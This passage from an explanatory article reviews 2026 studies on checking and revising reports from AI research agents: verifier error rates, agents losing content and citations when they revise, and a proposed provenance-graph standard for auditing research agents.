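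The loop can only be as good as its verifier. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited the verifier in a system that answers questions from European guidelines for heart doctors. The verifier had rejected claims 606 times, counting repeats of the same claim:

| What the audit found | Rejections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guidelines | 284 | 47% |
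| The claim was consistent with the guidelines | 235 | 39% |
| Another source showed that the claim was correct, and the guidelines didn't contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim matched a different version of the guidelines | 37 | 6% |

A loop that deleted every rejected claim would have removed 284 real errors and 285 claims that were correct or consistent with the guidelines. The count of real errors is fairly reliable because a clinical expert confirmed all of them. The audit covered only rejected claims, so it doesn't measure how many errors the verifier accepted.

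An unsupported claim may still be true. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial agents, first checks each claim against the agent's record and then, if necessary, against other sources. It counts a claim as a hallucination only if the record doesn't support it and other evidence refutes it. Between 42.7% and 91.5% of the claims flagged for lack of support were true.

Those claims are still fabrications in the sense used here, but the best way to fix a true one is to find a source. A loop that deletes it instead makes the report better supported but less informative. Searching again takes more work than deleting, so it may make sense to do so only for claims that affect the conclusion.

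A second model isn't necessarily an independent check. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that reviewer agents often see the same evidence as the writer. If the search missed the council pilot, the reviewer will find that the conclusion agrees with the two software trials and approve it.

### What gets lost in revision

Even when a reviewer asks for the right change, the agent may damage the rest of the report while making it. The January 2026 study by Chen and colleagues measured this. Five research agents each wrote a report and then revised it in response to one of three kinds of feedback:

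- **Content feedback** asked for something the report lacked, taken from an expert rubric for the question.
- **Format feedback** asked for a change in presentation, such as a summary at the start, that shouldn't have affected the content.
- **Self-reflection** only asked the agent to reflect on the report and revise it.

The researchers counted how often the agents did what the feedback asked. They also calculated a break rate, the share of rubric points the first draft covered, at least partly, that the revision covered less well. For the four agents that cite sources, they counted the claims that the cited pages supported:

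| Agent | Content requests met | Break rate after content feedback | Supported claims in first draft | After content feedback | After self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini deep research | 93.6% | 29.7% | 20.6 | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | 96.4 | 67.0 | 9.4 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research (GPT-4.1-mini) | 93.0% | 38.6% | 27.3 | 21.2 | 29.0 |
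| Tongyi DeepResearch | 90.2% | 31.5% | – | – | – |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 43.0 | 42.4 | 41.4 |

The agents nearly always added what the user asked for, but on average they lost or weakened 31% of the points they had already covered. Even requests to change only the format caused a loss of 21%. Perplexity's agent had by far the most supported claims in its first drafts, but after self-reflection 68% of its reports had no citations. A user who asks an agent to double-check its work could therefore get back a report without the sources needed to verify it.

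The break rate alone exaggerates the damage, because it counts only the points a new draft loses, and any new draft will probably lose some points and gain others. For example, LangChain's agent lost 8.5% of its earlier points after self-reflection, but its overall coverage rose by 3–4 percentage points. After content feedback, overall coverage fell for every agent except DR Tulu, even though the agents had been told about a missing point.

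Errors in the automatic scoring probably don't explain this. Two of the researchers reviewed 60 judgments where the automatic judge had marked a point as covered and then lost by an agent, and they agreed with 95.8% of them.

Chen and colleagues continued the content feedback until each agent had produced four versions, but the agents were still breaking 20–30% of their earlier points at the end. They also undid their own corrections. In its second version, Perplexity's agent met about 90% of the requests it had received, but by the fourth, it met only 66% of all the requests so far, even though the earlier feedback was still in its input.

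When a single message asked for several changes, the agents still made most of them and broke fewer of their earlier points. Collecting corrections and sending them together is therefore probably better than sending them one at a time.

Chen and colleagues tested two ways to limit the damage. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the feedback into a list of specific edits, and the agent received that list with an instruction to change nothing else. In the second, a separate model, Qwen3-30B, revised the report and could search the web up to ten times. These are the results for content feedback on 75 questions, compared with the first draft:

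| Agent and method | Break rate | Change in coverage | Change in share of cited claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ordinary revision | 29.6% | −3.7 points | −22.2 points |
| OpenAI, list of edits | 16.1% | +2.2 points | −26.3 points |
| OpenAI, separate reviser | 10.7% | +5.1 points | −30.4 points |
| DR Tulu, ordinary revision | 25.6% | +0.6 points | −4.1 points |
| DR Tulu, list of edits | 14.1% | +3.4 points | +1.3 points |
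| DR Tulu, separate reviser | 9.5% | +5.8 points | −8.4 points |

Both methods protected the content. For OpenAI's agent, however, the report that kept the most content also had the worst citations, possibly because a reviser can copy a point from the old draft without knowing which page it came from, or add new text without a good source. DR Tulu with a list of edits was the only combination that improved both coverage and support, and its gain in support was small enough to be due to chance.

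A stronger model probably won't fix this by itself. On ten questions, OpenAI's larger o3 deep research agent broke 19.1% of its earlier points after content feedback. After self-reflection it broke only 4.6%, but the share of its cited claims that had support fell by 21.7 percentage points. Ten questions are too few for precise figures, and both OpenAI models are now old. The researchers tested so few because each o3 report cost an estimated $5–8, or $20–32 for a first draft and three revisions.

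The study doesn't directly test a verify-and-revise loop, because its feedback was about missing content and presentation rather than false claims found by a verifier. But a model in such a loop must also change part of a report and leave the rest alone, which these agents did badly. The risk is greatest if the agent rewrites the whole report, whereas software that replaces only the sentence that failed verification can't damage the others.

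ClaimWriter makes this kind of local edit easier because each part of the report comes from claims with known sources. When a source changes, ClaimWriter can find the facts that came from it and revise the affected text. If the council corrected its figure for sick days, the sections on the software trials could stay as they were. Of the update methods that Wu compared, ClaimWriter carried the most changed facts into the revised report and was also more cost-effective.

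### Reports that a reader can audit

No automatic check catches everything, so a person may still have to check the important claims. Rasheed and colleagues argue that this checking will become the bottleneck as reports become easier to produce. They call a research agent auditable if an independent reviewer can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. The reviewer may use the report, the cited sources and a structured record of how the evidence led to each claim, but shouldn't have to repeat the research or piece the reasoning together from logs.

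They propose a standard called Auditable Autonomous Research. It relies on a provenance graph, a network that links sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. Each link states whether one item supports, contradicts or refines another, or is a prerequisite for it. The standard has four measures:

| Measure | Definition | The invented report |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete recorded path back to sources | 8 of 10 claims, or 80% |
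| Provenance soundness | Share of citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough to pass a set threshold | 6 of 8 citations, or 75% |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of the conflicts between sources that the report points out | The council pilot conflicts with both software trials, and the report mentions one conflict, or 50% |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to verify a claim | Three sampled claims take 2, 3 and 10 minutes, an average of 5 |

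Provenance soundness is the same as citation precision, and provenance coverage is close to counting the claims that have a source. Contradiction transparency and audit effort add more than these two do. A report that cites two favorable trials but doesn't disclose the conflicting council pilot can have perfect citations, but it would score zero for contradiction transparency. However, this measure counts only conflicts among sources the agent retrieved, so an agent that never found the pilot would have no conflict to report.

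Audit effort shows whether checking is practical. At five minutes per claim, a full audit of a 364-claim report like those in DEER would take about 30 hours. If every citation led to the exact passage and each check took one minute, the audit would take about six hours. As an easier substitute for timing experts, Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources on the path behind each claim. This assumes that a longer path takes longer to check.

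The standard is still a proposal. Rasheed and colleagues illustrate it with a made-up case in which two systems answer a question about language models from the same four sources. The system without a graph scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for contradiction transparency, while the one with a graph scores 1 on all three. Because the case is made up, these scores aren't evidence that the graph helps. Rasheed and colleagues also explain the soundness score of 0.25 in two ways, once in terms of valid citations and once in terms of complete paths, so the definitions probably need more work before teams can compare results.

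They answer the objection that graphs cost too much by arguing that software can check a graph in milliseconds per claim, whereas checking a report by hand can cost more than generating it. That may be true of checking, but a person or a model still has to build the graph correctly. If the same model that misreads a source also records that the source supports the claim, the graph will repeat the citation's mistake.

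They also argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because search systems match texts by similarity, and a study that refutes a claim can look very similar to one that supports it. This fairly describes one common search method, but the argument is less convincing for the whole agent, because the model then reads the text and can often tell the two studies apart.

An ordinary log of the agent's actions can't replace these links. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what influenced an answer from what supports it in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do. A search result can steer an agent towards a conclusion without justifying it. For example, a headline about happier workers might prompt the agent to look for falls in sick leave, but the headline isn't evidence that sick leave fell. None of the benchmarks in the survey's catalog tests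 the whole chain from an agent's actions to the evidence for its claims. Few of the systems protect their records against later changes, which matters if an auditor can't simply trust the agent's account.

Work on agents that run experiments comes closest to testing auditability. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Xcientist, a system that links source passages, design changes, code and results throughout a project. Before each stage, a "validation contract" lists what the system must produce and which checks the work must pass. Separate validators inspect the results before the next stage begins.

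The researchers audited Xcientist and three other systems on three research projects, with the same fixed budget for each audit. They checked whether sources matched the ideas attributed to them, whether the code matched the described method, and whether the experiments supported the conclusions. Adding up their counts gives these totals, in which one claim can appear more than once if it needed several kinds of support:

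| System | Checks | Confirmed mismatches | Impossible to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xcientist | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) |

Better records let the auditors settle far more claims. They had much less effect on the number of confirmed errors, and EvoScientist's error rate was almost the same as Xcientist's. The comparison of error rates is uncertain because some of the claims the auditors couldn't verify may also have been wrong. Xcientist's developers ran the audit. All three projects involved computer experiments, where code and result files give an auditor more evidence to check than a web page does.

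Even a report with good records needs a careful reader, since the specialists Huang and colleagues recruited often missed planted errors when working alone. Low audit effort could mean that the evidence is easy to find or that the auditor accepts claims too quickly. Researchers could distinguish the two by planting known errors in a report and measuring how many the auditors catch and how long they take.
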